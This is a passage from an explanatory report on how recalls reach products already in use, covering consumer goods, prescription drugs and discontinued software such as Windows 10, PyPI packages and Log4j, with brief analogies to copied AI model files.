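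A group of consumer organizations led by Public Citizen accepted that the cards were useful but thought the requirement too narrow and too dependent on paper. In joint comments published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), they suggested letting shoppers register at the checkout or sign up to be texted if the product is recalled. Manufacturers had made a similar suggestion to the CPSC. Registration at the checkout works better in principle because the buyer is present, the shop knows exactly what it is selling, and the buyer doesn't have to fill in a card at home. It also gives shops more personal data, so the consumer groups wanted privacy experts involved.

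A product's label can help the people whom a register misses. Durable infant products must permanently carry the maker's name and contact details, the model name and number, and the date of manufacture. A parent who buys a used stroller can compare these details with a recall notice even though the maker has no record of that parent. But the label helps only if the product has one and the parent has seen the notice or thinks to look for it. According to GAO, tracking label violations made up 26% of the violation notices that the CPSC sent to firms between 2016 and 2019, more than any other type.

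### When owners throw the product away

The completion rate understates the success of some recalls, because people who hear about a dangerous $10 toy may throw it away without telling the firm. GAO thought the rate might misjudge recalls of cheap products in particular. It criticized the CPSC for relying on this measure alone and recommended adding others.

Suppose a firm sold 1,000 night-lights, and owners had thrown away 300 broken ones before the recall. Of the other 700 owners, 60 claim a refund, 250 throw the night-light away when they hear about the recall, and 390 keep using it. The completion rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, even though the recall removed 310 of the 700 night-lights still in use, or 44%. Another recall could have the same 6% rate with all of the other 940 units still in use.

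NHTSA can partly avoid this problem by deducting scrapped cars from the number recalled. The CPSC has no similar record of discarded products, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those for vehicles. Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the 2017 workshop, argued that the agency should estimate how many products were still in use and allow for owners who had discarded or repaired theirs. That measure would be more informative, but it depends on estimates that a recalling firm has an incentive to skew in its own favor.

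The rate can also make a recall look better than it was. When the remedy is a repair kit, the agency knows how many people asked for the kit but not how many installed it. Firms supply the underlying figures in monthly progress reports, but GAO found that only 61% of firms had submitted these more than three-quarters of the time. Nancy Cowles, of the child safety group Kids in Danger, also objected that the 865-case analysis included only closed cases, since a recall with a poor response is more likely to stay open.

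Counting injuries after a recall is a much better test of its success for common accidents than for rare ones. A representative of the retailer Target said that it considered a recall effective if no further incidents followed. Cowles replied that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt, so they would count as successes from the first day. A child could also die from a recalled product five or ten years later.

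### The Galaxy Note 7

Some consumer recalls do far better than 6%. Samsung began selling its Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some of the batteries soon overheated and caught fire. On September 15, Samsung and the CPSC announced a recall of about 1 million phones in the United States. Samsung offered replacements with batteries from a different supplier, but some of these also caught fire. On October 13, the recall grew to about 1.9 million phones, including the replacements. Samsung had by then stopped making the model.

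Samsung could reach owners in ways that a toaster maker can't, because mobile carriers had accounts with many of them and Samsung could send messages to the phones. In early November, Samsung announced that owners had exchanged or returned nearly 85% of the recalled phones in the United States, and that a software update would stop the battery from charging beyond 60% and show a reminder of the recall. On December 9, with the return rate above 93%, Samsung said another update would prevent the remaining US phones from charging at all.

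The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the second update, saying that people without another phone might be unable to call for help during the holiday travel season. It sent the update in January 2017. Later that month, Samsung said that 96% of the roughly 3 million phones sold worldwide had been returned.

The great majority of US owners had given up their phones before an update first limited charging, so the updates can't explain most of that success. The phone's high price, a full refund or exchange, heavy news coverage and a ban on carrying the phone on flights all gave people reasons to act. The phones had also been on sale for only a few weeks, so few had passed to second owners.

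The updates mattered most for people who had kept their phones despite the recall. Even at a 93% return rate, about 130,000 of the 1.9 million phones had not been returned. Preventing a phone from charging soon makes it harmless, even if its owner ignores the recall. However, owners could avoid the update by keeping their phones offline. Samsung also needed the carriers' cooperation, and Verizon's objection was reasonable because disabling a product remotely can create a new danger for someone who depends on it.

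### Amazon and the buyer's address

Online purchases, unlike cash purchases, leave a record of the buyer. An online shop needs a delivery address, usually has an email address, and keeps a history of what each customer ordered. But the firm responsible for the product may have none of this if it sells through somebody else's website. In CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2018), the commissioners approved questions about this problem. They asked whether online platforms notified buyers directly in every recall and, if not, why not. They also asked whether firms had used credit card companies or shops' loyalty programs to find buyers.

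The dispute with Amazon was about whether the CPSC could require a platform to use its records. Under the Fulfilled by Amazon program, independent sellers list goods on Amazon's website while Amazon stores and ships them. In July 2021, the CPSC filed a complaint over more than 400,000 products: carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards. The legal question was whether Amazon was a "distributor" of these goods, and so had recall duties, or merely a service provider for the sellers. The Consumer Product Safety Act doesn't treat a company as a distributor just because it stores or carries other people's goods.

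An administrative law judge decided that Amazon was a distributor, and the commissioners agreed unanimously in July 2024. Their final order of January 2025, described in CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, requires Amazon to email the original buyers, show the recall on each buyer's "Your Orders" page and post the notices publicly. Amazon must also refund the full price to anyone who sends proof that they destroyed or disposed of the product. Some buyers of cheap products may not think the refund is worth the trouble.

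Amazon sued the CPSC in March 2025. The company challenged both the scope of the agency's actions and their constitutionality, according to Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon*. On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland rejected the challenge and entered judgment for the agency, the CPSC announced the next day. Amazon could still appeal. It said it had already implemented many of the remedies and was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

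The practical case for the CPSC's position is strong. A small overseas seller may be beyond the agency's reach and may not know who bought its hair dryers, whereas the agency can reach Amazon, which can email the buyers at very little cost. The main objection is that a company could become liable for other firms' defects because it happens to keep good records, which might encourage platforms to keep worse ones or do less for their sellers. A narrower law could require any platform with buyers' addresses to pass on a recall notice, while leaving the cost of refunds with the seller where possible. Lawmakers would face the same choice with hosting platforms that distribute AI models.

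Amazon's records identify the person who placed the order, but that person may have given the hair dryer away or sold it. The emails reach the new owner only if the buyer passes them on. The litigation also took more than five years, long enough for many children to outgrow the sleepwear.

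## How are drugs pulled back when patients are not on a register?

Pharmacies know who collected each prescription, but their records often don't show which lot, or production run, the medicine came from. Drug makers often recall only particular lots, so a recall can clear warehouses and pharmacy shelves much more reliably than patients' homes. This matters less than it would for a product that lasts as long as a car, because patients use up most medicines within weeks or months and need a pharmacy to get more.

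### Recalls, market withdrawals and withdrawals of approval

The FDA classified 321 drug recalls covering 755 products in 2025, according to its *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026). StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, lists wrong labels, defective products and incorrect potency as the leading causes of recalls. In 2012, for example, Pfizer recalled about a million packs of birth control pills because of a packaging error. In cases like this the drug itself is acceptable, so lots without the fault can stay on sale.

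A "market withdrawal", the FDA's term for a removal over a minor violation or none, can still involve a dangerous product. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, if someone tampers with bottles and nothing suggests that the maker or distributor was responsible, staff should recommend classing the removal as a market withdrawal, despite the possible hazard to health. News reports use "withdrawal" more loosely, for any drug that its maker stops selling. For example, Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

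Firms carry out recalls and market withdrawals, but the FDA decides whether to withdraw a drug's approval, which ends the firm's permission to sell it. The law entitles the firm to a hearing first, which can take years. In October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, because a follow-up trial had not shown that it worked. The maker contested the proposal, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Withdrawing approval stops lawful supply, but it doesn't retrieve doses that clinics and patients already have.

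### What the FDA can order

The FDA's regulations, in FindLaw's copy, describe a recall as a voluntary action by manufacturers and distributors. For most medicines the FDA can recommend a recall or formally request one, but it can't order one. The FDA manual lists two groups of medicines as exceptions:

- Biologics, such as vaccines and blood products. The FDA can order the immediate recall of a batch or lot that presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health.
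- Controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. If one will probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order firms and pharmacists to stop distributing it at once, after giving them a chance to consult the agency. It can later extend the order to a recall.

The FDA can also order recalls of food, medical devices and tobacco products, but not of an ordinary blood pressure tablet, because it is not a controlled substance. A bill introduced in the House in March 2026, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, would close this gap by replacing "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the relevant section.

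In practice, a firm has strong reasons to agree to a recall. By the time the FDA formally requests one, it generally has enough evidence to seek a seizure or a court injunction. FDA staff also prepare two public statements in advance, one to announce that the firm has begun a recall and the other to announce that it has refused. It's hard to tell how much the missing power to order a recall matters, because the agency counts a recall as initiated by the firm even if the firm acted on an FDA recommendation. It would matter most if a firm fought in court while patients kept taking the drug.

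If the company responsible for a drug has gone out of business, the FDA can warn the public or contact the drug's recipients itself.

### From the recall letter to the effectiveness check

Part 7 of the FDA's regulations sets out how a recall should run. Suppose a maker discovers that one lot of tablets is too strong. FDA medical staff assess the danger and give the recall a class, using the definitions in eCFR:

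- Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the harm may be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility.
- Class III means that the product is unlikely to cause harm.

The hazard committee normally has two working days for its assessment. The firm doesn't have to wait for the result before starting the recall.

The firm also has to decide how far down the supply chain the recall should go, which the regulations call its depth. Generally, class I recalls may extend to patients, class II recalls to pharmacies and other retailers, and class III recalls only to wholesalers. But the class alone doesn't determine the depth. Under the rule on recall strategy, also in FindLaw, the firm should consider how much of the product remains unused and whether patients can still get essential medicines, so some recalls deliberately leave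 tablets with patients.

The maker then writes to its direct customers, such as wholesalers. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the letter should identify the affected lots, tell recipients to stop distributing and using them, and explain what to do with any that remain. It should also give recipients an easy way to report whether they have any of the product. Under the FDA manual, recipients should reply even if they have none, because otherwise the maker can't tell whether they have no stock or haven't read the letter.

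Each recipient of a recall notice passes it on to its own customers, so the maker doesn't need a list of every pharmacy. But a wholesaler that fails to forward the notice can leave all of its pharmacies uninformed. A pharmacy that finds the recalled lot sets it aside so that nobody dispenses it, then returns or destroys it as instructed.

Returning recalled tablets can be inconvenient for patients. During the 2018 recalls of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, Express Scripts told customers in *Valsartan-Containing Products Recalled By Some Manufacturers* that their home-delivery pharmacy would not take the tablets back. For one manufacturer's tablets, patients had to request a return kit and allow two weeks for it to arrive.

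The recalling firm carries out "effectiveness checks", in which it visits, calls or writes to recipients at the chosen depth to ask whether they received the notice and acted on it. There are five levels of checking, which the last column below applies to a hypothetical recall involving 5,000 pharmacies.

| Level | Share of recipients contacted | Pharmacies contacted out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 5,000 |
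| B | More than 10% but less than 100% | 501 to 4,999 |
| C | 10% | 500 |
| D | 2% | 100 |
| E | None | 0 |

Checks at the lower levels can detect a widespread failure but may miss a small one. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 pharmacies never got the notice. If the firm picks 100 pharmacies at random, the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With a 10% sample, the chance falls to about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Even a perfect score at level A shows only that the notice worked down to the chosen depth. If that depth is the pharmacy, the check does not cover patients.

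Notices to doctors and pharmacists have gaps too. One study described by StatPearls found that the FDA used neither its Recall Alert System nor MedWatch, its safety reporting program, for 20% of class I recalls.

Drug recalls also produce no figure like NHTSA's completion rate for cars. Under the rule on status reports, reproduced by CustomsMobile, firms report how many recipients they notified, how many replied, how much product those recipients had on hand and how much they returned or corrected. This stock doesn't include tablets that patients have already taken. The FDA's annual report gives the number of recalls but not the share of recalled medicine that was returned.

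### Serial numbers that stop at the pharmacy

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 makes it easier to find affected packages before a pharmacist opens them. According to the compliance consultancy Freyr, each package of a prescription drug carries a square barcode containing a product code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiration date. Manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies have to exchange electronic records of each sale, package by package. In a recall, a wholesaler should be able to look up which pharmacies bought packages from the affected lot and contact only those.

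These requirements formally took effect on November 27, 2023, but the FDA gave the industry more time. The law firm Hogan Lovells treats the end of each group's exemption as that group's compliance date. FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period* gives the first three dates below.

| Group | Exempt until |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | August 27, 2025 |
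| Larger pharmacies and other dispensers | November 27, 2025 |
| Small pharmacies and other small dispensers | November 27, 2027 |

Small pharmacies were due to comply with electronic drug-tracing rules on November 27, 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports that on August 6 the FDA extended their exemption by a year. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small dispenser as one whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The agency is still assessing whether businesses of this size can trace individual packages electronically.

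Even when every pharmacy complies, the electronic trail will end at the pharmacy. A pharmacist may count 30 tablets from a large bottle into a small one and label it with the patient's name, but the barcode stays on the large bottle.

*Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* (Gadgil, Pavlakos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to work around this at the University of California, San Francisco, in partnership with the FDA. The software checked for new recalls every night, compared them with patients' medication lists and messaged anyone who seemed affected. It worked as designed in tests on invented patients and recalls, but the team decided not to put it into use.

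The hospital's records list what a doctor prescribed, but a recall concerns what a pharmacy dispensed. The hospital's drug codes leave out the manufacturer, so a recall of one company's lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, matched every patient prescribed lisinopril at that strength. If there were 1,000 such patients, the company supplied 20% of them, and one in ten of those had tablets from the recalled lot, 20 patients would be affected. The system would warn all 1,000, so 980 warnings would be false alarms. Adding the manufacturer would cut the warnings to 200, but only the lot number would limit them to the 20 affected patients.

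Pharmacies can supply part of the missing information, because they record the product code of each prescription they fill, and that code identifies the company. But Gadgil and colleagues noted in their *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* that tablets from different lots can end up in the same bottle.

All nine real patients who saw the prototype wanted such messages. Only two would have opened the link to the recall details without prompting, and five would have contacted their doctor's office as well as the pharmacy. The team worried that the messages would cause patients needless anxiety and create extra work for staff, which seems reasonable if most of the warnings are wrong.

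A simpler remedy would be to print the lot number on the patient's bottle. Patients could then check it against a recall notice, as car owners can check a VIN, without the need for a register. Gadgil and colleagues found that only Colorado, Delaware, Oklahoma, Wyoming and Puerto Rico required this as of August 2025. The FDA can't require it nationally because it has no authority over the practice of pharmacy, which the states regulate.

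### The valsartan recalls

The valsartan recalls are some of the best evidence of how quickly pharmacies and patients respond. In July 2018, regulators in several countries announced that some valsartan contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A change in the manufacturing process had introduced it, and affected tablets may have been on sale since 2012. Some companies recalled every lot they had made. Others had uncontaminated lots, which regulators listed so that patients could continue treatment, according to *Nitrosamine ARB Utilization*, a research summary.

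Eworuke, Shinde and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to valsartan products containing nitrosamine impurities*, followed valsartan use in health records from the United States, Canada and Denmark. They calculated what share of valsartan use in each quarter involved recalled products:

| Country and product group | Before or during the first recalls | October to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, recalled products with impurities confirmed by tests | 46.0% (July to September) | 13.9% |
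| Canada, recalled products not tested | 90% (second quarter) | 2.6% |
| Denmark, all recalled products | 41% (July to September) | 13% |

These are large drops for a few months, although the American figures are less impressive than they look. In the United States, use of a second group of recalled products, which regulators had not tested, didn't begin to fall until early 2019, perhaps because some of these recalls came later. The data also cover only what pharmacies dispensed, not how many old tablets patients returned, threw away or finished.

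A Canadian study by Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues followed 55,461 people aged 65 or older who had received valsartan that Health Canada recalled on July 9, 2018. Within a month, 73.8% had switched to another drug of the same type and 8.8% to valsartan outside the recall, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019). Most of this combined 82.6% presumably needed a doctor or pharmacist to arrange the change.

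Medical Xpress (2019) reported that after three months, 10.7% of patients had still not collected an alternative. Some may have had plenty of the old tablets left, and others may have stopped treatment, which can be more dangerous than the contamination. The researchers saw an immediate rise in emergency visits after the recall and thought the recall might have worsened some patients' blood pressure control.

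The US Department of Veterans Affairs anticipated this problem. When the recalls reached its supplies in March 2019, its pharmacy service recommended letters telling patients to keep taking the affected valsartan tablets until their next refill. A car maker would rarely ask drivers to keep using a dangerous part, but this was sound advice for valsartan because stopping suddenly carried more risk than a few more weeks of exposure.

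Many people also stopped taking valsartan that had no known problem. *Valsartan and Non-Valsartan Angiotensin Receptor Blockers & Nitrosamine Impurity and Switching Patterns*, a summary from the FDA's drug-monitoring program, the Sentinel Initiative, reports that total valsartan use fell substantially even though uncontaminated products were available. Patients who can't tell which lot they have may find it easier to avoid the drug entirely. That is manageable when several similar drugs exist, but it could seriously harm patients when there is no good substitute.

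### How use and expiration replace retrieval

A drug recall can succeed even if no patient returns anything. Suppose that patients take one tablet a day from 90-day supplies, and that their refill dates are spread evenly. On the day pharmacies stop dispensing a bad lot, the patients who have it hold anywhere from 0 to 90 days' worth. If they all carry on as usual, the share of those tablets still in existence after *t* days is

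$$S(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{90}\right)^2$$

The expression is squared because the number of patients with tablets left and the average number each of them has both shrink over time. After 30 days, 44% of the tablets remain, falling to 11% after 60 days and none after 90. In the loss formula for recalls, direct notice fixes nothing if tracing, contact or response is zero. Even then, patients use up the remaining tablets, provided that pharmacies have stopped supplying more.

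Medicines that people take only occasionally, such as painkillers, last much longer and can sit in a drawer for years. The expiration date sets a rough limit. Pharmacies remove expired stock, including any that a recall missed, and patients have a reason to throw old tablets away, though some will keep them. A file of model weights is not used up and has no expiration date.

However, patients use up the remaining stock by taking it, so this works only if those doses do little harm. NDMA, the impurity in valsartan, was dangerous mainly over years of use. Regulators estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of contaminated valsartan every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer. Eworuke and colleagues found that Americans used the products with confirmed impurities for an average of 167 days at a time. The FDA decided that it didn't need further studies of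 the cancer risk.

The 167-day average may understate some people's total exposure. The researchers counted a new episode whenever a patient had a gap of more than 30 days or switched to a different category of product, so one person could have several episodes. Some patients may have taken contaminated tablets on and off for six years before anyone discovered the problem, and a recall cannot reverse past exposure.

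When a drug is acutely dangerous, it would be indefensible to wait for patients to finish their supply. StatPearls describes steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center that were contaminated with fungus and caused 751 reported cases of meningitis and 64 deaths. A recall of a product like that has to reach clinics before they give the next injection.

Drug regulators can also tolerate incomplete retrieval because they control new supply. A patient who ignores every recall notice still has to go back to a pharmacy for more, and if the pharmacy has removed the bad lot, the next bottle will be safe. This control is also much of the reason that withdrawing a drug's approval works, since lawful sales end and the remaining doses dwindle without anyone tracing patients.

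This control covers only the licensed supply chain. Sibutramine, a weight-loss drug sold as Meridia, raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, and its maker, Abbott, stopped selling it in the United States in October 2010 at the FDA's request. Yet the FDA still finds it as an undeclared ingredient in other products, and it was among the substances named in the 35 public warnings about hidden drug ingredients that the agency posted in 2025. Any capsules left over from 2010 would have expired long ago, so other producers are evidently still using the chemical. Because their customers don't know they are taking it, they have no reason to ask a doctor or pharmacist about it.

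## What does an end-of-life notice do to software already installed?

An end-of-life notice ends the maker's fixes but, unlike a recall, leaves installed copies running. Discontinued software can therefore stay in use indefinitely, whereas a discontinued drug disappears from homes as patients finish it or it expires.

### Windows 10

Microsoft ended general support for Windows 10, a PC operating system, on October 14, 2025. In *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*, the company tells users that their computers will still work but will no longer get technical help, software updates or security fixes.

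A Windows 10 PC was no more dangerous on October 15 than it had been the day before. The risk grows as people find new flaws. Fixes for newer software can also help attackers, because they study the fixes to work out which flaws they close. In 2022, attackers did this with updates from the software company VMware within 48 hours, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government report on a different flaw.

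Microsoft's notice tells Windows 10 users that they can move to Windows 11 for free if their PC meets the hardware requirements, buy a new PC, or delay leaving by joining Extended Security Updates. Microsoft's *End of support for Windows 10, Windows 8.1, and Windows 7* gives the program's terms for personal PCs. The program provides only important and critical security fixes and lasts until October 12, 2027. Enrollment is free for people who sync their PC settings with Microsoft, and otherwise costs 1,000 points from Microsoft's rewards scheme or a single payment of $30. Businesses pay $61 per device in the first year, and the price doubles each year for up to three years, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 40% of Global Windows 10 Users Face Cybersecurity Risks*. Three years would therefore cost $427 per device.

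The extension shows that Microsoft can still deliver fixes to these PCs. Microsoft also plans to keep supplying security updates for its Microsoft 365 programs on Windows 10 until October 2028. So it made a business decision to end support while it could still reach the machines. There is a reasonable case for allowing such decisions, since maintaining an old version indefinitely costs money, and even the duty to repair a car for free eventually lapses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a minimum support period, generally five years, for most products with digital elements. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027.

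### How many PCs still run it?

Between a sixth and a third of Windows PCs probably still ran Windows 10 in mid-2026. The best single measure comes from Lansweeper, whose software inventories the devices on its customers' networks. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reported that 16.9% of the Windows devices in Lansweeper's data ran Windows 10 in July 2026. The true share could well be higher, because organizations that pay to track their computers may also replace them sooner than others do.

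HP told investors in May 2026 that at least three in ten of its PCs in use still ran Windows 10, according to Windows Latest (2026). StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to a sample of websites, put Windows 10 at 42.7% of Windows desktops in November 2025 (TechRadar, *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*) and 26.3% in February 2026 (Windows Report, *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*).

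StatCounter's monthly figures should be read with some caution. Its estimate of Windows 11's share of desktop Windows fell from 72.8% in February to 68.9% in July. The July figure comes from *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It seems unlikely that so many people went back to older versions of Windows, so at least part of the drop is probably sampling noise. The overall direction is clearer, as WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reported that Windows 10 had fallen to a record low in September.

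Lansweeper's data also give a rough idea of how quickly people respond to an end-of-life notice. According to Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*, which quotes The Register, Windows 10's share was in the low-to-mid 40s when support ended, 18.6% in June 2026 and 16.9% in July. The monthly fall had slowed from an average of about three percentage points to 1.7, which Lansweeper overstated as migration slowing to a crawl. Most of the remaining users may be harder to move. Small and medium-sized businesses, where 21.4% of machines still ran Windows 10, often can't afford replacements. Computer Weekly reports that Windows 10 is most common in industries such as healthcare and manufacturing, where it may be built into certified equipment that the owner can't easily upgrade.

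It's less clear how many of these PCs still get security fixes. Windows Latest interprets a Lansweeper figure of about 14% as the share of all PCs that receive the extended updates, which would be 83% of Windows 10 PCs. If the 14% refers only to Windows 10 PCs, 86% of them don't get the updates. The second reading fits better with The Register's description of the machines as often unpatched. It also fits Lansweeper's count of known security flaws, which averaged 1,903 on a Windows 10 device and 652 on a Windows 11 device. The count isn't conclusive, though, because old programs on old PCs could account for some of the difference.

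### Updates and the deleted Orwell books

Makers keep the most control over software that updates itself. The program regularly checks the maker's server for a newer version. If it finds one, it downloads the new version, verifies that it came from the maker, and installs it over the old one. Over-the-air vehicle fixes work much the same way.

A company can also use a connection like this to remove a product. In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-book readers. Customers found the books gone and their money refunded. An Amazon spokesman said that a third party without the rights had added the books through the store's self-service system (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*).

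The deletion worked very well as a recall because Amazon knew which accounts had bought the books and could remove them remotely, whether or not the devices' owners agreed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that copy protection on the books and Amazon's remote control of the devices made the deletion possible. If a customer had been able to save an unprotected copy on a computer, Amazon could not have deleted it this way.

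Amazon's deletion protected a copyright holder, and the books endangered nobody, so it was hard to justify entering customers' devices without asking. Stone noted in *Amazon Erases Orwell Books From Kindle* that Amazon's terms of service let customers keep a "permanent copy" of what they bought, and that a shop selling physical goods can't force its way into a customer's home to take them back. The episode also illustrated a more general objection, that a company able to remove a dangerous file can remove a lawful one just as easily.

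Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologized within a week (Associated Press, *Amazon.com CEO apologizes for Orwell incident*, 2009). The company also said it was changing its systems so that it would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances" (The New York Times, quoted in History of Information, *Amazon Sends Orwell eBooks Down the "Memory Hole"*). This promise limited how Amazon would use its control but left room for deletions in other circumstances. In October 2009, Amazon agreed to pay $150,000 to the lawyers of a high school student who had sued over the deletion (*Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books*, 2009).

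### Yanked packages

Programmers usually build on packages, which are pieces of ready-made code, and many download them from a public registry. The main registry for the programming language Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). A registry controls what it offers for download but not the copies people already have.

Suppose a package's authors discover that version 1.2 is faulty. They could delete it from PyPI, but many projects "pin" their packages, meaning that they specify an exact version so that every installation is the same. After the deletion, projects pinned to version 1.2 would fail to install, even if the fault didn't affect them.

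*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019), a technical standard for Python, sets out a compromise called yanking. A package's maintainers mark a release as yanked, and can give a reason, but the file stays on the registry. The program that installs packages must then ignore the yanked release if any other version meets the request. If none does, the installer may refuse the request, but the standard suggests allowing it if it names that exact version. The following table applies that suggestion to a package with versions 1.0, 1.1 and a yanked 1.2.

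| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A user asks for the package without naming a version | The installer chooses 1.1 |
| A user asks for version 1.2 or later | The installation fails |
| A project asks for exactly 1.2 | The installer supplies 1.2 and should show a warning |
| A computer already has 1.2 | Nothing changes |

In Stufft's account, a yanked file should seem to have disappeared when a person tries to install it, but should still be available when a computer is repeating an old instruction. This avoids breaking existing projects, but it also means that a project pinned to a dangerous version can keep installing it on new machines, with only a warning that someone may not read.

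Yanking a release therefore stops most new installations but allows some, and it does nothing to existing copies. PyPI's *Yanking* describes it as a "non-destructive alternative to deletion" and recommends it for releases that are broken, incompatible with earlier promises or insecure. Authors can reverse it if they yanked the wrong release.

The standard also covers mirrors, sites that copy the registry's contents. A mirror may omit a yanked file or keep it with the mark, but must not offer it without the mark. This works for mirrors that follow the standard and keep checking the registry, but a programmer who copied the file into another product has no reason to check. Similarly, removing a model from a hosting platform does not affect copies already downloaded.

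### Log4j

In December 2021, a dangerous flaw in Log4j caused an emergency. Log4j is a free package for the programming language Java that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. By then, people had copied Log4j freely for years, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages.

In 2013, the volunteers accepted a feature that a member of the public had proposed. It let Log4j treat part of a log message as an instruction to look something up, possibly on another computer. Attackers who got the right text into a message, for example by typing it into a form that the program logged, could make a program using Log4j fetch and run their own code. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10 because it was easy to exploit and required neither special access nor a mistake by a user.

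A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, and Apache released a corrected version the next day. Researchers soon found more problems, so Apache issued three further corrected versions by December 28. Anyone who updated promptly might have had to update again several times within three weeks.

The remedy was therefore free and available almost at once, but the copies were hard to find. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major security incidents, spoke to or requested information from nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It concluded that the lack of a "customer list" for Log4j had slowed the response. Apache didn't know who used its software or how, which is normal for free components. By contrast, an auto-parts supplier that recalls a part has sales records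 showing which car makers bought it.

Users often didn't know that they had Log4j. A hospital might buy a scheduling system that contained another company's reporting tool, which in turn contained Log4j, and an ordinary scan might not find it. The hospital would then have to wait for its supplier to produce an update, and the supplier might have to wait for the maker of the reporting tool. If there were three such steps and a firm or customer at each one had a 90% chance of installing the fix, only about 73% of the final systems would get it.

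The board spoke to groups representing organizations that used a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a product. None reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with these lists, though in theory the lists could have solved the problem. They described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, so computers couldn't search them reliably. Better lists would help organizations search their own systems, but they wouldn't give Apache a list of users.

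The search took a lot of staff time. One US cabinet department reported devoting 33,000 hours to protecting its own networks, more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. Organizations that couldn't update immediately used temporary measures, such as deleting the faulty part of Log4j, filtering suspicious traffic or disconnecting machines. The ones that coped best already had good records of their software and enough technical staff to act on them.

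In July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public, the board found that many organizations still hadn't fully fixed their copies. It predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer." The forecast is plausible because a fix spreads only when someone finds a copy and replaces it. A forgotten copy doesn't wear out, and even after a repair, an old installation package or system backup can bring the flaw back.

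Although vulnerable copies of Log4j survived, the board was not aware of any significant Log4j attacks on critical infrastructure, and it found less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted. The huge effort to fix or shield the most exposed systems probably helped. But the board warned that many organizations didn't record such attacks and that reporting was mostly voluntary, so the evidence could miss a good deal of harm.

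### Orders to remove unsupported devices

If the maker can't or won't make old software safe, a government can require the user to act. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this with civilian federal agencies. During the Log4j emergency, it ordered them to deal with the flaw within two weeks. A later emergency directive told them to account for all affected models of Cisco security devices and disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported.

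In February 2026, CISA turned this into a continuing duty with Binding Operational Directive 26-02. It covers "edge devices," such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organization's network and the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet published with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that hackers working for foreign states use unsupported devices to get into networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists the steps, which imply the following timetable:

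| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move unsupported software to a supported version where the maker offers one, unless this would disrupt critical work |
| May 2026 | Report which devices they have from a list compiled by CISA |
| February 2027 | Remove unsupported devices on that list, and extend the inventory to other devices |
| August 2027 | Remove the remaining unsupported edge devices they have identified |
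| February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

This approach avoids one of the hardest parts of a recall, since the maker doesn't have to know who owns its old routers. Each agency searches its own network, using the product names, version numbers and end dates on CISA's list. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that the list is not public. That may make it harder for attackers to find targets, but schools and small businesses can't use the list either.

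The agencies pay most of the cost, whereas a car maker pays for recall repairs. Agencies face no direct penalties for missing a deadline, according to TechSpot, although CISA and the White House budget office track their progress. The first deadline for removing devices is still two months away, so it's too early to know how well the directive works.

It also depends on an authority that CISA has only over civilian federal agencies. CISA can tell them to unplug a router because they are part of the same government, and it can ask them to prove that they did. For everyone else, the fact sheet is only advice, so a household can keep using an unsupported router until it breaks.

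## What does a copied model file lack that the other products have?

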